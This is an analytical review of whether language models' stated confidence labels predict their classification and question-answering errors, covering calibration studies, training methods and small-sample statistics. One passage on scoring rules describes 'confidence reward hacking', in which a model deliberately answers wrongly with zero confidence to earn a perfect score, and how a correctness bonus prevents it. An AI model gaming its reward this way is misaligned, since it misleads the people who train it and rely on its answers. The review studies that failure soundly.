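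GPT-4o's words ranked errors better than the areas suggest. Even a perfect ranking cannot reach 100, because a reviewer has to check at least as many items as there are errors. The area divided by 100 equals e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC, where e is the model's error rate. GPT-4o's error rates were 22.6% for stance, 37.5% for ideology and 30.5% for framing, which gives AUROCs of about 0.69, 0.67 and 0.57. The first two are close to the AUROC for GPT-4.1's ratings of baseball games.

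A small test on spam found no trend. *Llm Clasifier Confidence Scores*, a post on a personal website, reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 120 text messages was 100%, 94.5%, 92.1% and 100%, from the lowest to the highest verbal grade the model used. The model made only six errors, apparently three at each of the two middle grades, so one or two different answers could have changed the pattern. The post also contains what looks like an unedited chatbot reply to its author, which is a reason to give its analysis little weight. GPT-4o made no errors on the same messages, so the test can't show whether its grades track errors.

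There is more evidence from question answering, but it is less relevant. Godoy tested twenty models on Brazilian entrance exams and collected 270,900 answers, each followed by a confidence score from 0 to 10. Accuracy averaged 81.3% overall. It was above 90% at the two highest confidence levels and fell steadily as stated confidence decreased. This is the smoothest trend in any of these studies, and it covers a full scale instead of two levels.

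Another exam shows how a real trend can be of little use. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* gives results for four models on 237 questions, with a numerical confidence score for each answer. Splitting the answers at a score of 8 produces these error rates:

| Model | Wrong at a confidence of 8 or more | Wrong below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 76 of 222 (34%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
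| GPT-4o | 67 of 232 (29%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 30 of 234 (13%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33 of 232 (14%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

All four models were wrong more often when they stated lower confidence, although the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek V3 (P = 0.16) and the lower-confidence groups were tiny. Errors may well become more common here as stated confidence falls, but the levels don't pick out enough errors to be useful, because 206 of the 224 wrong answers (92%) had a confidence of 8 or more.

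*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* found almost no difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Twelve models stated their confidence as a percentage, which averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The gap was somewhat larger for the better models. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 64.4% when right and 59% when wrong. Qwen2-7B, the least accurate model, was slightly more confident when wrong.

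### What makes a model state lower confidence?

Errors can rise from one level to the next for several reasons. The text may lack the necessary information, two categories may fit equally well, the gold label may be disputable, or the model may have trouble with an item that a person would find easy. The reason matters if uncertain items will be sent to a reviewer, who can correct a model's mistake but cannot supply information missing from the text.

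Some bioassay descriptions lacked the information needed to classify them. Van Weesep and colleagues asked an expert to review 11 assays for which the models' majority answer on the detection method differed from the database. The expert decided that six could not be classified from their descriptions, most of which only mentioned efforts to develop a compound. All valid model answers for these six assays were given with low confidence. Several models' answers included both a statement that the text named no detection method and a guess at one. For one assay, the guesses ranged from fluorescence to visual observation.

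When two methods fitted, however, the same models did not lower their confidence. One description of a hepatitis C assay mentioned both measuring absorbance, which points to spectrophotometry, and a later step that used fluorescence. Three models chose spectrophotometry and three chose fluorescence, all with high confidence. For another assay, on bacterial movement, the expert accepted both methods, and the models split five to two between them, again all with high confidence.

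These are only a few assays, but they suggest that a model can report low confidence when the text lacks information, yet not when more than one category fits. That would be a serious limitation, since overlapping categories are a common source of the task uncertainty that Cook and Song consider typical of classification. For example, the message "I cancelled last week and you still took a payment" contains all the information needed but fits both billing and cancellation. A model that behaved as these did would choose one and mark its uncertainty LOW.

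In the baseball study, GPT-4.1 reported lower confidence when the evidence was mixed. For example, one fan praised everything except the $40 parking and gave a rating of 10, but the model predicted a 5 with Medium confidence. The prompt had defined Medium by mixed or limited cues, which may explain this response. Hong and colleagues therefore interpret the confidence level as a measure of how clearly the text indicates a rating, not of the model's internal certainty.

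A clear text can still lead to a wrong prediction. Another fan gave the day a 10 but wrote that this game was a 2 because the team had lost. The model predicted a 2 with High confidence. A third fan gave a 9 but wrote about being accused of stealing and threatened by security, and the model predicted a 1, also with High confidence. It is hard to call these misreadings, since a person with only the text might have made the same predictions. They are still errors by the gold label, and no confidence label based on the clarity of the text will flag them.

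Disputed gold labels create another kind of confident error. On the format task, the models' majority disagreed with the main database, ChEMBL, on 43 of 1,097 assays. BARD, a second database with more careful checks, covered 29 of the 43 and matched the models on 17. If BARD is right about these 17, the majority's error rate falls from 3.9% to 2.4%. The expert reviewed 17 of the disputed format assays, only four of which were among those where BARD matched the models. The expert agreed with the models on six immediately and on another six after seeing the evidence the models had cited.

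Such disputes distort the error rate most at the most confident level, where real errors are rare. If 2% of the gold labels are wrong and the model contradicts all of them, a level with a true error rate of 1% has a measured rate of about 3%, while a level with a true rate of 40% still measures close to 40%. Wrong gold labels therefore tend to make the levels' error rates look more similar than they are, unless the model also states lower confidence on the mislabelled items.

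The most useful label would be one that flags the model's mistakes on items that people find easy. The labels failed to do this for one assay in the bioassay study. Several models correctly cited evidence that the malaria parasite is a single-celled organism, which makes the format "organism-based" by the official definition, but they classified it as "cell-based". Van Weesep and colleagues use this case to warn that a prediction can be wrong despite high confidence and correct evidence.

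Confidence tracked errors better in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026). A model and human annotators judged which of two stories was more similar to a third and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Where people rated their confidence at 4 or 5, the model agreed with them in 94.6% and 97.0% of cases respectively if its own confidence was 5, but no more often than chance if it was 4.

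People were sure about all of these items, so unclear text is unlikely to explain the difference. The model apparently gave a 4 to comparisons that were difficult for it but not for people. Most of its ratings were 5, so there were fewer cases at 4, and oddly it agreed with people more often at 4 when they were less sure. The result is still rare evidence that a stated level can reflect more than the difficulty a human reader would notice.

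Difficulty alone can have a large effect on error rates. In a side experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), models classified whether a piece of reasoning cited a certain factor as grounds for a decision. Two people labelled the same 100 examples and noted whether each was clear. Across five models, error rates ranged from 3.8% to 10.1% on the 79 clear examples and from 23.8% to 47.6% on the 21 others. If a model's uncertainty labels merely reproduced the annotators' judgments of clarity, its error rate would rise steeply with its stated uncertainty, even though the labels would not reflect its own particular weaknesses.

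### A harder category can produce the whole pattern

Categories also differ in difficulty, so errors can become more common from LOW to HIGH even when the label is uninformative within each category. Suppose a model assigns 600 messages to delivery and 400 to cancellation, and that 5% of the delivery assignments and 30% of the cancellation assignments are wrong, whatever the uncertainty label. Suppose it also uses HIGH much more often for cancellation, perhaps because messages about cancelling often sound more complicated. HIGH will then have a higher error rate than LOW overall because more of its messages are in the harder category.

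| Predicted category | Wrong at LOW | Wrong at MEDIUM | Wrong at HIGH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 25 of 500 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Cancellation | 30 of 100 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| Both | 55 of 600 (9%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 55 of 200 (28%) |

The error rate in the bottom row triples from LOW to HIGH, but it does not change within any category, so the label adds no information about errors beyond what the predicted category already gives. A reviewer who checks all 200 HIGH messages finds 55 errors, but can expect to find 60 by ignoring the labels and checking 200 random cancellation messages.

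The pooled error rates also depend on the mix of messages. Suppose 900 of the next 1,000 messages are filed under delivery and 100 under cancellation. If the prompt is unchanged and the model behaves exactly as before, there will be 75 HIGH messages with about 15 errors, and the error rate at HIGH will drop from 28% to 20%.

Real categories can differ this much. In the bioassay study, when most models called an assay cell-based or biochemical, their label differed from the database's in 2% to 3% of cases, compared with 23% when they called it organism-based. Srinivasan and colleagues found four checklist criteria that GPT-4o-mini could not assess reliably, all about events that do not happen in every trial, such as stopping early. The model often treated the absence of such an event as a failure to report it. If it also stated Medium confidence more often on these criteria than on others,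 part of the difference in error rates between High and Medium comes from differences between the criteria.

For the baseball ratings, one can estimate how much of the contrast such differences could explain. The model predicted the exact rating for 62% of the fans who gave a 10 but only 12% of those who gave a 5 or a 6. In the extreme case where its confidence contained no information beyond the fan's true rating, and it gave High confidence to the ratings that were easiest to predict, about 47% of the High-confidence predictions and 20% of the Medium ones would be exact. The actual figures were 50.4% and 16.1%.

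The ratings could produce a gap of at most 27 percentage points, but the actual gap is 34, so the levels must contain some information beyond the fan's rating. Most of the gap could still come from the ratings. Their true share is probably lower than the maximum, which would require the model to assign its levels perfectly by a rating that it cannot see. A more direct test would compare High and Medium among responses with the same predicted rating, as in the rows of the invented table.

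The exam results from Brazil have the same weakness, but across subjects rather than categories. Average accuracy was 93.9% in human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics. If the models gave mathematics questions lower confidence scores overall, accuracy would fall with confidence even if the scores were no lower for hard mathematics questions than for easy ones. Godoy found that stated uncertainty rose with the difficulty the models perceived, but that could happen whether uncertainty varied within each subject or only between subjects.

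Pooling answers from several models can also create or hide a trend. Godoy's twenty models ranged in accuracy from 60.5% to 94.6%, so a trend could arise only because the better models stated higher confidence. By contrast, among the twelve models that answered clinical questions, the less accurate ones tended to state higher confidence. Qwen2-7B stated an average confidence of 75.5% but was 46% accurate, while GPT-4o averaged 63% and was 73.8% accurate. Pooling these models would make high-confidence answers look less accurate than they are within a single model such as GPT-4o.

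### Ambiguous items

Ambiguity is harder to separate out than category because it affects both the uncertainty and what counts as an error. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, examined its effect on question answering. They computed uncertainty scores from a model's output instead of using levels the model stated. One method was to sample several answers, group them by meaning and measure how widely they were spread.

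On questions with one plausible answer, errors were rare at low uncertainty scores and common at high ones, but on ambiguous questions the error rate was similar at low and high scores. One ambiguous question was what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are both acceptable answers, depending on what the question means. A model that alternates between them receives a high uncertainty score but makes no mistake.

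Adding information about ambiguity made the scores better at predicting errors. In one approach, Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and combined them based on how ambiguous each question appeared. This helped even on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that researchers usually treat as unambiguous, although about 16% of them are ambiguous.

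In these experiments, an answer to an ambiguous question counted as right if it matched any accepted answer, but a classification set usually has a single gold label per item. If billing and cancellation fit a message equally well and the annotator picked one at random, any model, however capable, will be wrong about half the time. A model that marks such messages HIGH will have a high error rate at HIGH, so the label will look as if it tracks errors well.

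It is successful in one sense, because the category really is uncertain. But scores track errors only weakly on ambiguous questions, which suggests that finer differences in uncertainty will not help much among such messages. Human review may not help much either. A reviewer given the message about the cancelled subscription has to choose between the same two categories and, without a rule for such cases, may contradict the gold label as often as the model does.

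## Why do models so rarely declare HIGH uncertainty?

In the two largest three-level studies, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 never used the least confident level. Ratings on finer scales are similarly skewed, although this evidence comes from question answering, not classification. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) gave models 161 questions about laboratory images, such as how many cells a photograph shows. The models answered in free text and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 chose 4 or 5 for more than 96% of their responses.

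The four systems in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reported a confidence of 8 or more out of 10 on 94% to 99% of their answers, including most of their wrong ones. Scores that high correspond to LOW uncertainty.

### Accurate models need few HIGH labels

HIGH labels should be rare when a model is usually right. Suppose HIGH means at least a 50% chance of error. If 10% of the items meet that definition, the overall error rate must be at least 5%. The share of items that meet it therefore can't exceed twice the overall error rate. In the bioassay format task, where the error rate is about 4%, the maximum is about 8% of the items.

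A model also has less reason to declare HIGH uncertainty when it has fewer categories to choose from. If it picks the category it considers most likely, it must think that choice has at least a 50% chance of being right when there are two categories, and at least a 25% chance when there are four. If HIGH uncertainty means less than a one-in-three chance of being right, a model with only two categories should never use it. GPT-4o-mini chose between MET and NOT MET, so it could be partly justified in never reporting "Low" confidence in its 886,788 judgments, depending on what "Low" was supposed to mean.

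Accuracy can't explain the skew in *VIALS*, however. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 26.5% of the questions correctly, which was the joint best result, and Mistral Medium 3.5 only about 8%. The prompt defined a confidence of 4 as "likely correct". If "likely" means at least a 50% chance, the same arithmetic allows a 4 or 5 for at most 53% of Gemini's responses and 16% of Mistral's. (The accuracy figures come from runs without the confidence request, but the request would have to change accuracy enormously to close this gap.)

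On the nursing exam, too, more errors did not lead to more low confidence scores. GPT-4o made 71 errors in 237 answers and DeepSeek V3 made 35, but each stated high confidence in exactly 232 answers.

Not all models show this skew. Seven of the nine models whose confidence Lau and colleagues compared used the grades from 1 to 3 often enough for analysis. These seven received the same questions and prompt as Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, so the difference must lie in the models themselves, and their training is an obvious possible cause.

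### Training that favours confident wording

Language models first learn to predict text that people have written. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, point out that most people are badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks and that much of this text is not by experts. A model that imitated the text perfectly would copy its poor calibration. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it gives a reason to doubt that imitation alone would teach a model to state its confidence accurately.

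Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject responses that express doubt, or reward models give those responses lower scores, the language model will learn to avoid expressing doubt.

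*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that both a reward model and human raters were biased against expressions of doubt. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with an expression of certainty 0.82, and statements with an expression of doubt −1.86. The human raters had no preference for expressions of certainty.

These results are hard to transfer to prompts that demand an uncertainty label, because such prompts remove the option of a plain statement. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) offers closer evidence from explicit confidence scores. It attached random scores to responses and compared how reward models rated the same response with a high score and with a low one. All the reward models tested preferred the high score, to varying degrees, although the scores were unrelated to whether the response was right. Models trained with RLHF were also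 overconfident across the study's question-answering and mathematics datasets.

Stated confidence can still be informative after preference training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that several RLHF models stated confidence that was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. But RLHF can damage the calibration of token probabilities too, so this comparison is a weak test, and a model can pass it while still rarely stating low confidence.

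Newer training methods often reward a model only for getting a checkable answer right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that this can encourage guessing. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't encourage the model to label a guess as HIGH uncertainty.

### Undefined levels and habitual answers

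If a prompt does not define LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, the model has no set threshold for each label and may default to the one it usually gives. Numerical scales show a similar pattern. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models given a scale from 0 to 100 answer with a small set of round numbers, and that their confidence was more informative on a scale from 0 to 20. The stated value therefore depends partly on how the model tends to use the scale it is given.

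Defining the labels does not reliably get models to report high uncertainty. The *VIALS* prompt described all five confidence grades, from "essentially guessing" at 1 to a clear interpretation with little meaningful uncertainty at 5, yet two models used grades 4 and 5 almost exclusively. GPT-4.1 was also given a definition of "Low" confidence when it predicted the baseball ratings, but it never chose that label. Neither study ran the same items without definitions, so the skew might have been stronger without them.

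### Uncertainty that does not reach the label

A model may also have internal information about its likely errors and still write the same label every time. Guo, Gu and colleagues (*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, 2026) looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered factual questions and then stated its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers used its internal activations to estimate which digit it was about to write, and grouped the digits into LOW, MID and HIGH confidence, labels that the model itself did not write.

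Before training, the model gave most of the probability to the HIGH-confidence group whether its answer was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues then trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples responses, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Confidence in a right answer raised the score, and confidence in a wrong one lowered it. After training, many errors moved to the LOW-confidence group, and confidence in correct answers became less extreme.

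| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Wrong answers with confidence of 0.3 or less | 7.4% | 65.0% |

The ECE figures may be unreliable. An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training, so the published 0.383 must have been calculated from different answers or with a different criterion of correctness. The overall ECE after training also varies between 0.036 and 0.133 in different parts of the paper. These discrepancies are too small to explain the shift in the wrong answers.

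The trained model's scores also separated easy questions from hard ones much better, which lowering confidence across the board would not necessarily have done. Guo and colleagues compared the confidence stated for each question with the share of repeated attempts that were correct. For questions with a confidence of at least 0.7, this share rose from 23.6% to 78.1%. For those below 0.3, it hardly changed, from 7.1% to 10.0%.

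The trained model still left part of the confidence scale almost unused. Only one of its 1,611 wrong answers had a confidence above 0.3 and up to 0.5, and it used seven different values in a test on 500 questions. The same training made another model, Qwen2.5-7B, state mostly low confidence. A model can therefore learn to report uncertainty and still rarely use a middle grade.

Guo and colleagues found that training barely changed the model's internal representations where it writes its confidence, and conclude that training sharpened a signal that already existed. The finding suggests this, but training could also have added to the signal. Kapoor and colleagues provide more direct evidence that such a signal can exist without this training. Like Kale, they left the language model unchanged and trained a small predictor on its activations, here taken after the model had read the answer. On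 multiple-choice questions, which have fixed options as classification does, the predictor outperformed confidence elicited by prompting. On open-ended questions, good results required changing the language model too.

### How a scoring rule can reward truthful confidence

Training can correct the skew only if truthful confidence earns the best score. The squared error behind the Brier score has this property. Suppose an answer has a probability η of being right and the model states a confidence p. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong, so the expected error is:

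η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = p² − 2ηp + η = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − η)² is smallest when p = η. The model therefore scores best when it outputs the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 and a confidence of 1 has 0.30. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome would not work as well, because exaggerated confidence would score better. The expected difference is 0.42 for a confidence of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a confidence of 1.

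The formula also applies when the model can choose from only a few levels, because (p − η)² is smallest for the level whose value is nearest to η. If LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH uncertainty stand for a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of being right, the model should choose LOW when η is above 87.5%, MEDIUM when it is between 65% and 87.5%, and HIGH when it is below 65%.

A model that can also change its answers might exploit the rule by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. This gets a perfect score because the remaining error, η(1 − η), is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls the gaming of such rewards "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can arise on practical datasets. One remedy it describes is a fixed reward for correct answers. Guo and colleagues' reward includes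 this bonus. It is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which equals a bonus of 1 for being right minus the squared error. With truthful confidence the expected reward is η², so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply squared error directly to the tokens that express confidence. Their method takes the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each permitted value i, from 0 to N, after it has written an answer. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is:

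loss = sum over all i of qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

This loss is the squared error averaged over the values the model might write. Its average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest to η. Training requires answers marked right or wrong, but not a target confidence for each answer. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require several steps of reasoning, in four minutes on four graphics processors.

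They trained the models on numerical confidence and tested them on five datasets, once with numbers and once with the words high, medium and low. The table gives averages over the datasets before and after training.

| Model | ECE, numbers | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 | 0.572 → 0.651 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 | 0.552 → 0.629 |
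| Ministral 8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 | 0.519 → 0.664 |

The last column is the most relevant to uncertainty labels. Training with numbers made the words better predictors of errors too, though still modest ones. Before training, the words predicted errors little better than chance, even though the prompt defined each one as a third of the scale from 0% to 100%. The prompt's examples may be part of the reason. The only "low" example was a response that ignored the question and linked to a survey, so a model that followed the examples closely would use "low" only for irrelevant responses.

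Li and colleagues also had Llama state its numerical confidence before the answer. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.592 to 0.674 when the answer came first, but only from 0.595 to 0.643 when the confidence came first.

Neither research team tested its method on ordinary text classification. Li and colleagues came closest with StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. On that dataset, training raised the AUROC of the three words from 0.628 to 0.649 for Llama and from 0.596 to 0.639 for Qwen, but lowered it from 0.535 to chance level (0.500) for Ministral. Training also lowered Ministral's accuracy from 67.7% to 62.0% when the model stated its confidence in numbers.

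Calibration also depends on the training questions. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.041 when Li and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA, but 0.231 when they trained it on school mathematics. A classifier would probably need to be trained on graded examples from its own task or a very similar one.

### More HIGH labels can carry the same information

A model can change how often it uses each level without the levels becoming better at identifying errors. Guo and colleagues tried two simpler methods on 500 questions. In one, they asked the untrained model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. The share of wrong answers that received a confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 39.7%, but the ECE barely improved, from 0.357 to 0.340.

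The other method, temperature scaling, adjusted every stated confidence with the same formula, fitted on answers already marked right or wrong. This lowered the ECE to 0.185 but left the AUROC unchanged, because the formula keeps the answers in the same order.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to flag uncertainty during its reasoning, before the final answer. The flag is a two-level label, present or absent, and it comes before the answer just as an uncertainty label can come before the category. A right answer earned 5 points without the flag and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the flag and none with it. Under these rewards, flagging gives a higher expected score whenever the answer has less than a 57% chance of being right.

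| Share of responses with the flag | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 39% | 69% |
| Wrong answers | 46% | 82% |
| Right answers | 3% | 36% |

The trained model flags far more of its errors, but also more than a third of its right answers. The AUROC calculated from these shares rises only from 0.71 before training to 0.73 after, so most of the change looks like a lower threshold for flagging answers. The comparison is rough because only 59% of the responses before training included a final answer line. A lower threshold suits a user who would rather check too many answers than miss an error.

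A prompt can lower the threshold for HIGH without any training, for example by telling the model to mark the most uncertain tenth of the messages HIGH. This guarantees more HIGH labels, but a model could meet the quota by picking messages at random.

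## When HIGH does appear, does it carry information?

When HIGH labels are rare, they can be strong evidence of error but still cover very few of a dataset's errors. In the invented set of 1,000 items, five of the ten HIGH items are wrong, compared with 6.8% of all items. The other 63 errors are labelled LOW or MEDIUM.

### What one HIGH label is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a label should change the estimated chance that an item is wrong. It is the share of wrong items that have the label, divided by the share of right items that have it:

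likelihood ratio of HIGH = (5 ÷ 68) ÷ (5 ÷ 932) = 0.0735 ÷ 0.00536 ≈ 13.7

The odds of an error before seeing the label are 68 to 932, or 0.073. Multiplying these odds by the ratio, 13.7, gives odds of 1 after seeing the label, which is a 50% chance of error.

| Uncertainty label | Share of wrong items | Share of right items | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 66.2% | 91.7% | 0.72 | 5% |
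| MEDIUM | 26.5% | 7.7% | 3.4 | 20% |
| HIGH | 7.4% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 50% |

A LOW label barely changes the estimate, from 6.8% to 5%, because most wrong items are LOW too.

The likelihood ratio can also be used to estimate how often HIGH items would be wrong on a dataset with a different error rate. If 20% of all items were wrong, the odds of error would be 0.25 before the label and 3.4 after it, so a HIGH item would have a 77% chance of being wrong. If 2% were wrong, that chance would be 22%. Both figures assume that the model still gives HIGH to the same share of wrong items and the same share of right ones, which may not be true on a new task.

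### How many errors the level finds

The share of errors found under HIGH depends on how often the model uses it:

share of errors found = share of items labelled HIGH × error rate at HIGH ÷ overall error rate = 1% × 50% ÷ 6.8% = 7.4%

Only ten items (1%) were labeled HIGH, and 68 items (6.8%) were wrong. Even if all ten HIGH items were wrong, they would account for only 15% of the errors.

The AUROC of the invented set, 0.630, also depends very little on the HIGH label. The wrong item is labeled HIGH in only 4,635 of the 20,025 correctly ranked pairs (5 wrong items at HIGH × 927 right items at MEDIUM or LOW). It is labeled MEDIUM in the other 15,390 (18 wrong items at MEDIUM × 855 right items at LOW).

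Merging HIGH and MEDIUM into one level would give an AUROC of 0.628, while merging MEDIUM and LOW would give 0.534. Nearly all of the labels' ability to rank errors in this set therefore comes from MEDIUM, although a single MEDIUM label is much weaker evidence of an error than a single HIGH one.

### How precise is an error rate from ten items?

Five errors in ten items do not establish an error rate of 50%. The usual way to express the imprecision is a 95% confidence interval, from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For small groups, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed error rate p in n items, and z = 1.96, it is:

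(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small groups. For no errors in three items, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though three items are too few to show that errors never happen. The Wilson interval is 0% to 56%.

| Uncertainty label | Errors | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 45 of 900 | 5% | 4% to 7% |
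| MEDIUM | 18 of 90 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| HIGH | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |

The likelihood ratio of 13.7 is just as uncertain. A standard approximation gives it a 95% interval from about 4 to 46.

Estimating an error rate of 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 HIGH items (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1²). A model that uses HIGH for 1% of items must classify about 9,600 items to produce that many. Only the 96 HIGH items need gold labels, but comparing their error rate with that of LOW items also requires gold labels for a sample of LOW items.

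### Testing HIGH against LOW

Ten HIGH items can still be enough to show that HIGH has a higher error rate than LOW. Fisher's exact test asks how often random labelling would produce a difference this large. The LOW and HIGH groups together have 910 items and 50 errors. If the ten HIGH labels fell on random items among the 910, they would hit 0.55 errors on average. The probability that they hit exactly k errors is:

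C(50, k) × C(860, 10 − k) ÷ C(910, 10)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing the probabilities for five or more errors gives 0.00008, or about 1 in 12,000. The more familiar chi-square test uses an approximation that is unreliable when the expected number of errors in a group is below about five, as it is here.

The same test gives a much weaker result for HIGH against MEDIUM, with a probability of 0.047. If one of the five wrong HIGH items had been right, the probability would be 0.15. This set therefore gives strong evidence that HIGH items are wrong more often than LOW items, but not that they are wrong more often than MEDIUM items.

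If HIGH has too few items for a clear result, merging it with MEDIUM and testing again biases the test when the decision to merge depends on the results. With uninformative labels and the usual threshold of 0.05, each test has up to a 5% chance of a false positive. A researcher who runs both tests and reports the better one has up to a 10% chance.

Merging also changes the claim being tested. If none of the ten HIGH items were wrong, the merged group would still have 18 errors in 100 items, all from MEDIUM, and its error rate would differ significantly from that of LOW (p < 0.0001).

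Merging levels is fair if it follows from what the levels mean. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a misinformation detector that sorts texts into six risk bands, the middle two of which signal uncertainty. The statistical problem is the same here, although the bands do not come from a language model grading itself. The 29 texts in the two uncertain bands had a higher error rate than the 124 in the other four (p = 0.0026). For another comparison, with groups as small as 10 and 21 texts, the study reports Wilson intervals but no chi-square test because the counts were too low, though Fisher's test would have been possible.

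### Levels that never appear

A level that a model never uses has no error rate, but its absence still puts an upper limit on how often the model would use it. If the model's true rate of using the level is r, the probability that the level does not appear in n independent items is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. If the level never appears in n items, its true rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three).

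Hong and colleagues found no "Low" confidence in 10,428 responses from GPT-4.1 predicting baseball, which puts the upper limit on the rate of "Low" answers at 0.03%. For the 886,788 checklist judgments that Srinivasan and colleagues collected from GPT-4o-mini, the limit is about 3 in a million. That limit is too low, because each article contributed about 42 judgments, which are not independent. If we count articles instead, at most about 0.014% of similar articles would receive a "Low" judgment. The limits for each study apply only to the same model, prompt and kind of text.

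### Rare levels in real studies

Published error counts for a classifier's least confident level seem scarce. One of the clearest examples of lower confidence levels being informative comes from *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, in which GPT-5 judged story similarity. It compared 100 triplets of stories and ended each reply with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The prompt defined 1 as two stories too similar to tell apart consistently.

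Two people annotated each of the 100 triplets, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 81% of the 200 comparisons. On the 69 triplets where it chose 5, it agreed with them in 92.8% of comparisons. Where it chose 2 or 3, agreement was close to chance. It never chose 1, so by the rule of three, the true rate at which it would do so is below about 3%. The counts below are derived from these figures.

| Stated confidence | Triplets | Disagreements with annotators | 95% interval |
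|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (LOW uncertainty) | 69 | 10 of 138 (7%) | 3% to 16% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 31 | 28 of 62 (45%) | 29% to 62% |
| 1 (HIGH uncertainty) | 0 | | |

The intervals treat each triplet as one observation because two people judging the same stories tend to agree. The intervals are far apart, and a disagreement rate of 45% is almost as high as the 50% expected from a coin flip between two stories.

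The annotators' own disagreements explain part of the high rate. They disagreed with each other on 14 triplets, where GPT-5 had to disagree with one of them whatever it chose. But even if all 14 were among the 31 less confident triplets, GPT-5 would still have contradicted both annotators on 7 of the other 17.

A confidence below 5 has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 here, compared with 13.7 for HIGH in the invented set. But it covers 28 of the 38 disagreements (74%), and the AUROC is about 0.76 if 2, 3 and 4 count as one level. A moderately informative level that the model uses for a third of the items can therefore cover far more errors than a very informative one that it rarely uses.

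The study set its cutoff of 5 after measuring agreement on these 100 triplets, so the contrast may be smaller on new ones. Keeping only judgments with a confidence of 5 also favours easy triplets, according to the study. But its main comparison of human-written and model-written stories showed the same trends with and without the filter.

The nursing exam in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* is closer to the invented table, though it tests question answering rather than classification. The table groups all confidence scores below 8 into one rare level.

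| Model | Wrong below 8 | 95% interval | Likelihood ratio below 8 | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 10 of 15 | 42% to 85% | 3.5 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% | 9.4 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2 of 3 | 21% to 94% | 12.8 | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 12% to 77% | 3.8 | 6% |

Gemini 2.0 Pro's likelihood ratio and share of errors found are both close to those of HIGH in the invented set. But the ratio is based on three answers, and the published result (P = 0.049) would no longer be significant if one of them changed. These data suggest that a low score makes an error more likely, but they do not show by how much for any single model.

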